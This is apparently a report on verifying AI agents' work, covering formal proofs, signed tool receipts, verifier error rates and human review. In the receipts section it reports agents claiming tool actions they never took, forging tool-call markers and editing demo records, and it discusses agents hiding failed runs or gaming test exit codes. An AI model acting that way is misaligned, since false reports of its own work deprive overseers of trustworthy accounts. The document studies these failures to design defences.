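In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) compiled 96 projects from OpenAI's library of formal proofs. This is independent evidence that the code works, but Aryal studied the structure of the proofs and did not examine whether their statements were the right ones.

The study also helps explain why a valid formal proof can be hard to learn from. A proof normally introduces intermediate claims to make the argument shorter or clearer. In 40% of OpenAI's proofs, the intermediate claims made the proof longer, compared with 13% in Mathlib.

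Outside review of the written manuscripts was patchy. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and Lean specialist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be right or repairable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop.

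One of the most prominent results is a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said the proof had simplified his own work. But it was still unverified in late November, and Kim didn't know whether anyone understood it, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays a Financial Times article. Researchers may therefore build on a theorem before anyone has checked it.

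Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that its model failed to solve, which would help readers judge the proofs that lack Lean certificates. If a model gave wrong proofs for 3,600 problems and screening caught 98% of them, for example, the release would still contain 72 wrong proofs. Readers can't realistically estimate how many released proofs are wrong unless they know how many attempts failed and how the company screened them. The number of failed attempts doesn't matter, however, for a Lean proof of the right statement.

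### Correct proofs that were not new

In October 2025, OpenAI employees made a claim that no proof assistant could have corrected. Kevin Weil, a manager at the company, wrote on X that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on 11 more. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed these problems, and Thomas Bloom keeps a list of them on his website.

Bloom replied that "open" on his site meant only that he personally didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers he had missed. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the researchers deleted most of the posts and admitted the mistake.

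None of the ten supposed breakthroughs was a new proof, but the literature search was useful because solutions to such problems are often scattered across old papers. Lean could have verified every proof in those papers, and the word "unsolved" in Weil's post would still have been wrong. Bloom could correct it because he knew how he had compiled the list.

Novelty can also be a matter of degree. Mathematicians use structures called *groups* to describe symmetry, and OpenAI published a proof that some groups cannot be approximated by simpler ones in a particular way. The result stunned Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge. When he and his colleagues studied the proof, they found that it combined ideas already in the literature and was less novel than it had seemed, according to Scientific American.

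The First Proof challenge avoided part of this problem by setting ten research-level problems that its organisers had already solved, so experts could compare the AI's attempts with known solutions. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten and published the results in February 2026. In *Our First Proof submissions*, OpenAI acknowledged that correctness in such specialised fields is hard to establish without expert review. A formal proof is more valuable for an open problem, which has no known solution to compare with.

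### Software and other work with a formal specification

A proof assistant can also check a proof about software, if someone writes an exact specification of what the program must do. Researchers have done this for seL4, the core of an operating system, and for CompCert, a C compiler. Such a proof covers every input that the specification allows.

A program's specification can be wrong in the same ways as a theorem statement. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that it return a list in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement, and Lean will accept a proof that it does. The specification also has to require that the output contain exactly the items in the input.

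Writing the proof used to be a large part of the work, but AI is quickly reducing it. Quanta Magazine reports that Anthropic's agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days in September 2026, and that by November the company could do it in 30 hours. A startup, Axiom Math, formalised the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof spans tens of thousands of pages, and says it found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers in the process. But as recently as May, Meta claimed in a paper to have formalised 26 textbooks, and the paper was full of errors, so the speed of a formalisation isn't evidence of its quality.

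Even as proofs become easier to produce, they still need a specification, and most work doesn't have one. Customers often discover what they want only when they see a draft. A full specification for the Bun port would have had to describe everything the old program did, including undocumented behaviour that users relied on. Legal reviews and research reports also depend on judgments that are hard to state exactly.

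Parts of such work can still have exact rules. A shop could prove that its refund program never pays back more than the customer paid, provided the payment records are correct, but it couldn't prove that a customer's kettle arrived broken.

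## What should a receipt contain, and what does it prove?

A receipt should identify one action, its inputs and outputs, and the time, and carry a signature that the producer could not have made. Such a receipt proves that the holder of the signing key recorded that action, but not that the action was the right one or that the result is good.

### Why text is not enough

Harnesses often shorten a long session by replacing old messages with a summary, which can remove the evidence that a tool ran. In TechNewsWorld's *The Safety Feature That Taught an LLM to Lie*, Avi Cavale, founder of the AI development platform Quarterback, describes a coding agent that began to report actions it hadn't taken. When a user told it to close an issue, it replied, "Done — issue #377 is now closed." It hadn't called a tool, and the issue was still open. The same model did such tasks correctly in fresh sessions.

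The developers suspected that the model could no longer distinguish what it had done from what it had only described. To each summarised turn, they added a text marker listing the tools the agent had called. After seeing many of these markers, the model began to write them without calling the tools. The harness copied the false markers into later summaries, where they looked exactly like real ones and gave the model more examples to imitate.

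This is one founder's account, with no figures and no named model, so we can't tell from it how common the problem is. But the explanation is plausible, because language models tend to continue patterns in their context, including text markers. Cavale fixed the problem by relying on the harness's own record of tool calls, which the model can't add to by writing text.

*Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) traced 35 failed agent runs back to the action that caused each failure. In 29 of them, the agent was acting on an entry in a compressed summary. No tool output supported 22 of those entries, and three others contradicted the output. The agent couldn't tell these entries from the supported ones.

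A file that the agent can edit has the same weakness. Willison has Claude demonstrate finished features with Showboat, a tool that records commands and their outputs in a document. He has seen agents edit the document directly, so the outputs in it may not be what the commands returned.

### A receipt signed by the harness

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes NabaOS, a system that makes a receipt whenever a tool runs. The harness signs the receipt, and the model gets the tool's output and the receipt's identifier, but never the signing key.

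| Field | Content | What a verifier can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A unique code | Whether the call that the agent cites exists |
| Tool name | For example, `email_search` | Whether the agent used a suitable tool |
| Input hash | A fingerprint of the request | Whether a saved copy of the request is the original |
| Output hash | A fingerprint of the raw result | Whether a saved copy of the result is the original |
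| Result count | For example, 3 | Whether the agent reported the right number |
| Facts | Senders, prices, dates and similar details | Whether the agent reported these details correctly |
| Time and duration | When the tool ran and for how long | Whether the call belongs to this task |
| Signature | A code computed with the secret key | Whether someone has changed a signed field |

A *hash function* such as SHA-256 turns any amount of data into a short fingerprint, called a hash. SHA-256 hashes are 256 bits long. The same data always gives the same hash, changing a single character gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. So a verifier with a saved email search can hash it again and compare the result with the hash in the receipt. But anyone can compute a hash, so a hash alone doesn't show who made the receipt.

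NabaOS adds a secret key with a method called HMAC:

$$\text{HMAC}(K, m) = H\big((K \oplus p_1) \,\|\, H((K \oplus p_2) \,\|\, m)\big)$$

Here $H$ is the hash function, $m$ is the content of the receipt and $K$ is the key. The operation $\oplus$ combines the key bit by bit with a fixed public constant, $p_1$ or $p_2$, and $\|$ joins two pieces of data. Without $K$, the model can't compute a valid signature for a call that never happened.

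HMAC uses the same key for signing and checking, so anyone who can check a receipt can also forge one. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for controlling agents' actions, avoids this by requiring public-key signatures. The signer uses a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The specification also requires fields that NabaOS lacks, including the person the agent was acting for, the policy that allowed or blocked the action, and anyone who approved it. Those fields would matter for a refund that needs a manager's consent.

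#### Following a false claim

Suppose a user asks for messages from Alice. The search returns one email, but the agent replies, "I found three emails from Alice about the deadline." NabaOS instructs the model to label each claim with its type of evidence and cite the receipt behind it, so the agent labels the claim as direct tool output and cites the search receipt. The verifier finds the receipt, recomputes its signature, and flags the claim because the receipt records one result instead of three. If the agent had never searched, it would have had no receipt to cite, and an invented receipt identifier would have failed the lookup.

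The words "about the deadline" are harder to check. If the email's subject is "Deadline update", the facts on the receipt support those words. If the agent worked out the topic from the message, it should label the topic as an inference, and the verifier checks only that the email exists. A model can weaken this check by labeling its inferences as direct output, but this doesn't weaken the comparison of counts.

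The agent could also cite the wrong receipt. Suppose it had searched for Bob's emails as well and found three. That receipt would have a valid signature and the right count, so only the sender's name in its facts would expose the mistake.

Basu writes that changing a receipt's result count would invalidate its signature, but the signing formula in the paper covers only the identifier, tool name, two hashes and time. Someone with access to the stored receipts could change the count from 1 to 3 without invalidating the signature. A verifier could still catch this by counting the results in a saved copy of the output, but signing every field would be simpler.

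#### Detection rates and costs

Basu tested NabaOS on 1,200 responses with planted errors and 600 clean ones, in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish. The tool outputs were simulated.

| Planted error | Share detected |
|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when the tool returned results | 91.3% |
| A wrong detail, such as a name or price | 89.1% |
| A wrong count | 87.6% |
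| An inference presented as tool output | 82.3% |
| A source the agent never opened | 78.4% |

Each type of error appeared equally often, so the overall detection rate should be the average of these six rates, about 87%, but the paper gives 91%. NabaOS raised false alarms on 4% of the clean responses. A classifier that used only features of the response, without receipts, detected 68% of the errors and raised false alarms on 10%.

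A lookup should always detect that a receipt doesn't exist, so errors in matching sentences to receipts probably explain why NabaOS missed 5.8% of invented calls. The labels are one weak point, since models supplied them in only 85% to 92% of responses. NabaOS treats an unlabelled response as having no evidence.

The check added about 12 milliseconds per response and needed no further model call. Zero-knowledge proofs, the alternative in the paper's title, can show that a particular model produced a particular output, but Basu says they take minutes per query. They also don't show whether the output is true, because a model can run correctly and still state something false.

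These results come from errors that Basu inserted systematically, such as changing "3 emails" to "5 emails". Real agents' mistakes may be subtler, and a misleading paraphrase can match every field on the receipt.

NabaOS protects against a model's mistakes, but it requires trust in the *operator*, the person or company running the agent. The operator controls the harness and holds the key, so a dishonest one could sign a receipt for a search that never happened. The tools must also be reliable, because the receipt for a refund call stays valid even if the payment system later drops the refund.

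### Tying each claim to its evidence

A genuine receipt can end up attached to the wrong claim, as with Bob's emails. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, try to prevent this by recording exactly where each claim appears in the agent's output:

$$\rho = (j, f, u, v, h)$$

The claim is in event number $j$ of the run, in the text field $f$, from character $u$ up to character $v$, and $h$ is its hash. The receipt identifies the evidence just as precisely, with the document, the position of the passage, the quotation and its hash. It also records which version of the document the agent saw and whether the agent had permission to read it. A final hash then joins everything together. In simplified form:

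$$D = H(\text{run log} \,\|\, \text{claim} \,\|\, \rho \,\|\, \text{evidence} \,\|\, \text{source version})$$

If someone moves the receipt to another claim, another run or a later version of the document, $D$ no longer matches. Hu and colleagues made 1,280 such substitutions, and their verifier detected 1,275 of them. When they moved only the claim, it detected 99.2%. A system that stored citations and run logs separately detected 18%, and giving both records the same run number raised that to 23%. Most of the benefit for these cases therefore came from linking the claim to the record.

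#### Replaying the run

An auditor can check whether the saved files still match their hashes, which takes 1.3 milliseconds, or run the agent again to see whether it does the same thing, which takes about 17 seconds. In the researchers' tests, well over 99% of runs passed both checks, but the model, tools and documents were frozen. On a live website, prices and stock would have changed, so a different result wouldn't show that the original record was false.

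#### When a valid receipt supports a false claim

Suppose a shop's policy reads, "Refunds over $100 need a manager's approval." An agent cites that sentence to support the claim, "Refunds under $100 need a manager's approval." The quotation, its position and every hash are correct, but the claim is wrong.

Hu and colleagues tested this kind of failure on 384 human-labelled pairs of claims and passages. A check of the receipts alone accepted 94% of unsupported claims. The researchers then added a simple program that requires every number, name and date in the claim to appear in the passage and looks for contradictory words. It accepted 7% of unsupported claims and rejected about 15% of supported ones. A model judge accepted 12% and rejected 11%, and took 0.73 seconds per pair, compared with a fraction of a millisecond for the program.

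The program would probably still accept the refund claim, because it checks for only 23 pairs of contradictory words. Most are colours, and "over" and "under" isn't one of the pairs.

#### Who must be honest

This design requires trust in the software that runs the agent and logs what it sees. A dishonest operator could show the agent a forged document or log a tool result that never existed, and the receipt would preserve the falsehood. The hashes also don't use a secret key, so someone who can rewrite the entire record can recompute them. An auditor can detect this only with a copy of the original hash that the operator can't change. Hu and colleagues suggest a signed public log or secure hardware for deployments that need this protection, but didn't test either.

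### When the receiving service signs

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) describes Sello, a protocol in which the service that receives an agent's request, not the operator, signs the receipt. For the kettle refund, the payment system would sign. A separate *owner*, for whom the agent acts, reads the receipts.

The process works as follows:

1. The owner's agent presents an access token that also contains the owner's public encryption key.
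2. The service checks the token and carries out or refuses the request.
3. It writes a receipt with the type of action, hashes of the input and output, the result and the time.
4. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it and sends it to a public log.
5. The owner finds the receipts for that token, checks the signatures and decrypts them.

The log is append-only. Each new entry changes a summary hash that independent witnesses sign, so the log's operator can't rewrite an old entry without being detected.

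A compromised agent or operator can't forge the payment system's signature. Figuera points out that receipts like Basu's lack this protection, because the operator controls the software that makes them. Even when the service signs the receipt, the owner has to trust that service, the party that issued the token, and the registry that lists each service's public key. A service working with the operator could sign a false receipt.

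The operator can also keep actions out of the owner's search results. If the agent changes a local file, no outside service issues a receipt. If it makes a call with a different token, the owner's search won't find the receipt. Even with an honest operator, the log might return only 10 of 20 matching receipts, and all 10 would pass their checks. Figuera suggests using several logs or downloading the whole log, but Sello doesn't yet guarantee that a search returns every matching receipt.

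Even a genuine receipt from the payment system shows only what the system had recorded when it issued the receipt, so the owner also needs a later record that the payment went through.

Many services will never sign anything for an agent, but *VET Your Agent* (2025) describes a way to get evidence from an ordinary website. A separate notary takes part in the encrypted connection between the agent and the site, and the agent and notary can't complete the connection without each other. The notary signs a commitment to the exchange without ever seeing the readable text. The agent's side can then reveal selected parts and show that they came from that site.

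| Design | Who makes the record | Who must be honest | What a dishonest operator could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| NabaOS | The harness | The operator and the tools | Sign receipts for calls that never happened |
| *Actions with Receipts* | The harness and its log | The operator and the sources | Log false observations, or rewrite the whole record |
| Sello | The service that receives the call | The service, token issuer and key registry | Act where no service sees it, or collude with one |
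| Notarised web connection | The agent's side and a notary | The notary and the website | Reveal only the parts that suit it |

A team that runs its own agent and mainly worries about the model's mistakes can use receipts from its harness. A customer who relies on someone else's agent to move money has more reason to want a receipt signed by the payment system.

### Older methods and current use

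Developers had a similar problem before AI agents, because people who download a program can't see which code and tools produced it. in-toto provides formats for signed records of the steps in building software, including one for test results. An early version of the SLSA specification defines a *verification summary*, a format for a verifier's statement. It records the verifier, the policy, the time and whether the result was passed or failed.

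Hu and colleagues also cite Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, and C2PA, which attaches signed records to images and other media. Sello's log derives from Certificate Transparency.

Some software builds already use such records. Gradle's *Attestations* describes a product that publishes in-toto records of the build tool, the Java version and the sources of a program's components. These records describe how a package was built, but they don't show whether an agent's report matches it.

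Receipts for agents are less established. Figuera surveyed seven other projects and found none that combined a signature from the receiving service, encryption for the owner, a public log and a way for the owner to search it. He chose those four criteria, and Sello is the only design that meets them all. Some of the projects have released software, including Signet, which lets a tool server sign its responses, and Pipelock, which signs records next to the agent, on the operator's side. Figuera doesn't say how many people use them. He puts Sello's adoption at zero and says that services currently have no reason to issue such receipts. That could change if a law required them or if payment systems made settlement depend on them.

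### Privacy, storage and keys

Receipts can expose the data they are meant to protect. NabaOS stores extracted facts, such as an email's sender and subject, while Hu and colleagues store quotations. A team therefore has to limit who can read the receipts and how long it keeps them.

Replacing the data with hashes doesn't always hide it. If a receipt contained the hash of a refund amount, someone could hash every amount from one cent to $1,000 and look for a match. A laptop can make those 100,000 attempts in under a second. Adding a long random value before hashing prevents this, but the team then has to store that value too.

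Sello encrypts its receipts, but anyone reading the log can see which service signed each one and which receipts share a token. This might show a competitor how often a company's agent uses a particular supplier. Anyone who holds a token can find all its receipts but can't read them.

Receipts are small. Sello's are 467 bytes, and on a laptop they took about 0.45 milliseconds to make and 0.28 to check, excluding the time to reach a public log. In Hu and colleagues' tests, a receipt and its run log together came to about 13 kilobytes, or 13 gigabytes for a million runs. That doesn't include the source documents, which the team also has to keep in every version an agent cited, because nobody can repeat the check without them.

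Keys need the most continuous care. Anyone who steals the HMAC key can forge any NabaOS receipt. In Sello, if someone steals a service's key, the owner rejects receipts logged after the key is revoked, but forgeries logged between the theft and the revocation still pass. Sello uses the log's time because the thief could write any date into the receipt. Owners may keep a copy of the key registry for up to 24 hours, so some could go on accepting a revoked key for a day. If the owner loses the decryption key, all the old receipts become unreadable.

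### Which evidence does each claim need?

A verifier should ask for evidence that would look different if the claim were false. The table gives examples for five common claims.

| Claim | Evidence to require | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "All tests pass" | The exact version of the code (the commit), the command, its exit code, the full log and the environment | The tests may not cover the change |
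| "I reviewed every file" | A record of each read, by file and line | The agent may have missed a fault in lines it read |
| "I issued the refund" | The payment system's record of the amount, recipient and current status | The customer may not have been entitled to it |
| "The method scored 85%" | The raw data, the code and the results of every run | The experiment may not answer the question |
| "This source supports the point" | The quotation, its location and the version of the source | The source may be mistaken |

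Some of these records are easy to get subtly wrong. For a file review, the harness should log the lines it passed to the model. If a tool opens a 2,000-line file but the harness cuts the output after 500 lines, a record that the tool opened the file would overstate how much of the file the model saw.

For an experiment, the harness should give each run a number when it starts. If an agent runs five versions and reports only the best, it can supply a genuine receipt for that run, but the four missing numbers will show that there were other runs. This works only if the agent can't run experiments outside the harness.

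A team can start by requiring receipts for claims that would lead someone to merge code, send money or stop checking. Statements that no decision depends on, such as an agent's remark that it found the code confusing, don't need one.

### A receipt for "all tests pass"

Suppose the kettle shop asks a coding agent to change its refund program so that customers can't get back more than they paid. The agent makes the change and reports, "All tests pass." The shop's build server, which the agent can't alter, runs the tests and issues the receipt below. This example receipt is invented, and its hashes and signature are shortened.

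```json
{
  "receipt_id": "b7e1c2d4-5a90-4c1e-9f37-2d8a6e40c915",
  "claim": {
    "text": "All tests pass.",
    "location": "final message, characters 212 to 227"
  },
  "code": {
    "repository": "shop/refunds",
    "commit_before_change": "41c09e7a...",
    "commit_tested": "8d3f52b6...",
    "uncommitted_changes": false,
    "test_files_changed": []
  },
  "run": {
    "command": "python -m pytest tests/",
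    "started": "2026-11-24T10:14:02Z",
    "finished": "2026-11-24T10:15:37Z",
    "exit_code": 0
  },
  "environment": {
    "system_image": "sha256:c81e09...",
    "python": "3.13.1",
    "installed_packages": "sha256:7ab4f2..."
  },
  "results": {
    "found": 412,
    "passed": 409,
    "failed": 0,
    "skipped": [
      "test_bank_holiday",
      "test_currency_yen",
      "test_old_receipts"
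    ]
  },
  "log": {
    "file": "build-8841/output.txt",
    "hash": "sha256:e5520d..."
  },
  "signature": {
    "signer": "shop build server",
    "key": "build-2026-11",
    "method": "Ed25519",
    "covers": "all fields above",
    "value": "9f3ac6..."
  }
}
```

The verifier should confirm that the tested commit is the version the shop is about to release. If the agent edited the code after the tests ran, the receipt applies to an earlier version. The field for uncommitted changes covers the case where the tests pass only because of a file that isn't in the commit.

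The *exit code* is the number a program returns when it stops, and 0 normally means success. It means little without the command that produced it, because an agent could run only one easy test file or add an instruction that returns 0 whatever happens. The shop should therefore choose the command in advance. The environment matters because the same tests may fail with another version of Python or of an installed package.

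This receipt also shows that the agent's sentence is slightly too strong. Of the 412 tests the server found, 409 passed and three were skipped. The skipped tests may be unimportant, but a single field reading "passed" would have hidden them. in-toto's format similarly lists the names of tests that passed, failed or produced warnings.

### What the test receipt leaves unproved

Everything on the receipt can be true even if the refund program is wrong. Suppose a customer who paid $60 and has already received $40 back asks for another $30. The agent's code approves the request because $30 is less than the original $60 payment. The shop has now refunded $70 on a $60 order. None of the 409 tests included a second refund, so none of them failed.

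The receipt shows that the agent changed no test files, so the test suite is the one that existed before the new rule. If those tests also pass on the earlier commit, they show only that the change hasn't broken anything they check, not that the new rule works. The shop should ask for a second receipt in which at least one relevant test fails on the old code and passes on the new.

A *coverage report* would add a list of the lines that ran during the tests. If none of the changed lines ran, the tests didn't check the change. But a test can run a line without checking its result. To find out whether any test checks a changed line, the build server can break that line on purpose and run the tests again. If they all still pass, no test depends on that line being right.

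These checks would still miss the second refund if the agent had added one test in which a customer who paid $60 asks for $70. That test fails on the old code, passes on the new code and exercises the changed line, so every receipt would be in order even though the program and its test were based on the same misunderstanding.

Someone who knows how the shop handles refunds has to supply the missing test case, in which a customer who paid $60 and has already been refunded $40 requests another $30. The program should refuse the request. With that test in the suite, the build server would issue a receipt with an exit code of 1.

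## How should a release decision use the verdict?

How much a release decision should rely on the verdict depends on how often the verifier is wrong, how much of the work is good to begin with, and how much harm a mistake would do. For example, a pass may be enough to send a draft to a colleague but not to send a payment.

### What a gate lets through

Suppose agents claim to have completed 1,000 tasks, and 700 of the results are good. The table applies the error rates of two verifiers to these assumed numbers. Rosset and colleagues measured the rates on their internal set of web-agent runs. An older verifier passed 45% of failed runs and rejected 24% of good ones, while the Universal Verifier passed 1% and rejected 32%.

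| Of 1,000 claimed completions | Older verifier | Universal Verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Good results released | 532 | 476 |
| Bad results released | 135 | 3 |
| Total released | 667 | 479 |
| Share of released results that are bad | 20% | 0.6% |
| Good results held back | 168 | 224 |
| Bad results held back | 165 | 297 |

The Universal Verifier stops 132 more bad results than the older one, but it also holds back 56 more good ones.

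For any other case, let $g$ be the share of claims that are good, $p$ the false positive rate and $q$ the false negative rate. Then:

$$\text{share released} = g(1-q) + (1-g)p$$

$$\text{bad share of released work} = \frac{(1-g)\,p}{g(1-q) + (1-g)\,p}$$

The next table keeps the error rates fixed and changes only $g$.

| Share of claims that are good | Bad share, older verifier | Bad share, Universal Verifier | Good results the Universal Verifier holds back, per 1,000 claims |
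|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6% | 0.2% | 288 |
| 70% | 20% | 0.6% | 224 |
| 50% | 37% | 1.4% | 160 |
| 30% | 58% | 3.3% | 96 |

More than half of what the older verifier releases is bad when the producer is weak. When a strong producer's work is 90% good, the strict verifier holds back 387 results, 288 of which are fine. Reviewers who find that most of the held results are good may start approving them without looking closely.

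The share of good work varies this much in practice. The Universal Verifier marked 16% of runs as successful for one agent and benchmark that Rosset and colleagues tested, and 71% for another. A team therefore has to estimate $g$ from its own labelled work.

The 1% figure is also uncertain because it comes from fewer than 70 failed runs. One more mistake would have more than doubled it. On the external set, the Universal Verifier passed 8% of failures and rejected 31% of good runs. At those rates, if 700 of 1,000 results were good, 24 of the released results would be bad, about 5% of the total released.

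### When a check is worth its cost

Let $c$ be the cost of checking one result, $H$ the harm done by one bad release, and $D$ the cost of holding back one good result, including the delay and the time someone spends clearing it. Without a check, the expected harm per claim is $(1-g)H$. With one, the team pays $c$ every time, still suffers $(1-g)pH$ from the bad results that get through, and loses $gqD$ on good results held back. The check pays when the harm it prevents is larger than what it costs:

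$$(1-g)(1-p)H > c + gqD$$

Suppose a check costs $1 and holding back a good result costs $5. With the Universal Verifier's internal rates and 70% good work, checking costs an average of 1 + 0.224 × 5, or $2.12, per claim. If a bad release does $H$ dollars of harm, the check prevents an average of 0.297$H$ per claim, so it is worth running when $H$ is more than about $7.

An internal draft may fall below that line. If a colleague will read it anyway and could fix a mistake in a few minutes, $H$ might be $3. A $40 refund sent to the wrong person is well above the line, unless the shop can get the money back. A published report is even further above it, because a correction doesn't reach everyone who read the first version.

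The team only needs to judge whether $H$ is above or below the break-even point, not find its exact value. But $H$ is an average, so a rare disaster is easy to overlook. If most bad releases are trivial but one in a thousand would expose customers' records, the team should include that exposure in the estimate even if it has never happened.

When 90% of the work is good, the break-even point rises from $7 to about $25, because there are fewer bad results to catch and more good ones to hold back by mistake. Anthropic's engineer similarly found that a stronger model made the evaluator an unnecessary expense on easier tasks.

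The same reasoning can decide between two verifiers. If they cost the same per check, then by the first table's figures the Universal Verifier is the better choice when 132 bad releases would do more harm than holding back 56 good results, which is true whenever $H$ is more than about 0.42 times $D$.

*VReAct* (2026), a pilot study of verification layers for agents, recommends running simple programmatic checks on everything, because they add almost no overhead and catch empty, malformed and repeated outputs. It recommends model judges only where the likely failure is a well-formed but unsupported answer.

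#### Actions that nobody can undo

Being able to undo an action lowers $H$, but only if someone notices the mistake in time. A team can revert a faulty code change in minutes, but it can't unsend the wrong invoices the program sent while the change was live.

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) builds this distinction into a gate for agents' tool calls. Reversible calls run through a transaction buffer without waiting for a person. By default, a person must approve every irreversible call. Verifying an agent's *skill*, a package of instructions for a kind of task, can remove that step, but only for the actions and targets that the verification covered. A skill verified for refunds up to $100 would still need a person's approval to refund $500.

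### "Not verified" as a third verdict

A verifier with only two verdicts has to call work good or bad even when it lacks the evidence to tell. If the payment system is offline, a verifier can't establish whether the kettle refund went through, so the accurate verdict is "not verified".

*FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier for financial agents. A language model extracts the figures, periods and units from an agent's answer and the evidence, and programs then apply up to five kinds of check. One check tests whether a cited document was public by the date in the question. The verifier rejects the answer if the document came out later, and abstains if it can't establish the publication date. It accepts an answer only when every applicable check passes.

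On 357 multi-step answers from financial agents, the published counts imply this breakdown:

| Verdict | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 69 | 21 |
| Reject | 65 | 135 |
| Abstain | 33 | 34 |

The abstentions split almost evenly between right and wrong answers, so neither "pass" nor "fail" would have described them. Releasing them would have raised the share of released answers that were bad from 23% to 35%, and a gate that reported them as errors would have been wrong about half the time.

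Each rejection is supposed to rest on a proven violation, yet 65 of the 200 rejected answers were correct. The researchers don't analyse why, but one possible reason is that a language model still decides which facts a complete answer must contain, and the verifier rejects any answer that lacks one of them. Producers therefore need a way to contest a rejection.

The verifier did far better when it could check figures against companies' official filings. On 600 such answers, it abstained four times and accepted one wrong answer. A model judge accepted 120 wrong answers in the multi-step test, but it had no access to the filing tables, so the comparison favours the new verifier.

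A third verdict, "unknown", is useful only if the release gate doesn't count it as a pass. *AIRA* (2026), a checklist for inspecting AI-written code, has reviewers mark each item as pass, fail or unknown, and states that "UNKNOWN does not mean safe". For important checks, an unknown counts as a failure until someone has tested the running program.

Some passes belong in the third category too. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Claude models on plausible but wrong patches. In one setting, the Haiku model accepted 28 wrong patches, although it had named the defect in 16 of those reviews. It may have treated the missing behaviour as not required by the original request. A gate based only on the verdict would have released all 28, while a gate that held any pass with a specific fault in its findings would have caught those 16.

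### What to do when evidence is missing

The simplest response is to hold the work until the evidence arrives. This suits the offline payment system, because the shop can wait an hour before telling the customer the money is on its way. The hold needs a time limit and a named person to handle the case when that limit passes, or the customer will hear nothing.

It makes sense to rerun a check that failed for a temporary reason, such as a server timeout, but not to keep rerunning it until it passes. If a verifier wrongly passes a piece of bad work 10% of the time, and its mistakes are independent between runs, five attempts give that work a 41% chance of passing at least once.

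*When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (2026) proposes a rule for repeated attempts that adds up evidence over the rounds and releases an answer only when the total crosses a threshold. In one example, the visible checks kept giving a wrong answer a high score. Two simpler rules released it within two rounds, but the new rule never did, because the accumulated evidence reached only 5.5 after ten rounds, short of the threshold of 10. The new rule can also delay correct work. In another example, it released a correct program in the seventh round, four rounds after a simpler rule did.

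A producer can also narrow its claim to what the evidence supports. If the agent opened only one of the customer's two earlier orders, the gate can release the refund and change the message to say that one order still needs checking. *LabourCrew* (2026), a system that drafts opinions on labour law, can release an opinion in full, release part of it or withhold it. A program checks every quotation against the statute and removes any claim whose quoted words aren't there. But removing a sentence can change the meaning of the rest. If the deleted claim stated an exception to a rule, the opinion now states the rule too broadly, so the verifier should check the shortened version too.

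The last option is to ask a person. This is right when the missing piece is a judgment, such as whether the customer deserves an exception to the refund policy. People have limited time to answer, so this option runs out before the others.

### How much can people review?

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineers' output with AI. The measure of output was the number of merged *pull requests*, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they are added to the product. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

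By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the figure for early 2025. Because the company also had more developers, total volume grew 3.1 times. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the load on each one doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |
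| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |

Since the volume of pull requests had tripled, the number with a human comment probably rose by about two-thirds. But the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold, if the percentages and the volume figures share a baseline. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, and handled the extra load by approving more pull requests without comment.

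Quality didn't visibly collapse. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix soon after merging AI-written code than to open a new feature. These measures are coarse, as He and colleagues acknowledge, and would miss faults nobody had noticed yet. The company gave its developers unlimited AI tools and had many new projects, so its gains are probably larger than most firms would see.

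Such figures can easily mislead, as open-source projects show. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents on GitHub and found that 61% had no review. In projects that also had human-written pull requests in the sample, 29% of the agents' pull requests went unreviewed, compared with 35% of the human ones. A person reviewed 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the human ones in these projects. Much of the overall gap between agents' and humans' pull requests therefore comes from which projects use agents, rather than from people accepting AI-written code without review.

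In those shared projects, about a quarter of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% of those on human-written pull requests. Counting a comment as a review can therefore overstate how much a person examined the code.

### Do reviewers catch the faults?

A reviewer who sees that the automated checks have passed may review the work less carefully. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was either correct, had a defect that made the checks fail, or had a defect that the checks missed. Participants readily spotted the defects that made the checks fail. They often overlooked the others because they ran only general checks or misread evidence of the fault, and they remained highly confident when they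 did.

This is consistent with people deferring to a passing status, but it doesn't prove that they do, because the silent defects may also have been harder to find. A direct test would show two groups the same defect, with a passing status for one group and no status for the other.

An AI-written review doesn't necessarily help the human reviewer either. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* cites a controlled study in which such reviews changed where expert developers looked. The experts found more minor issues, but they didn't find additional serious ones or save time. A gate that shows people the verifier's findings first may draw their attention away from faults the verifier missed. A team can avoid this by having the person record a judgment before seeing the verdict, as the annotators of the external web-agent runs did.

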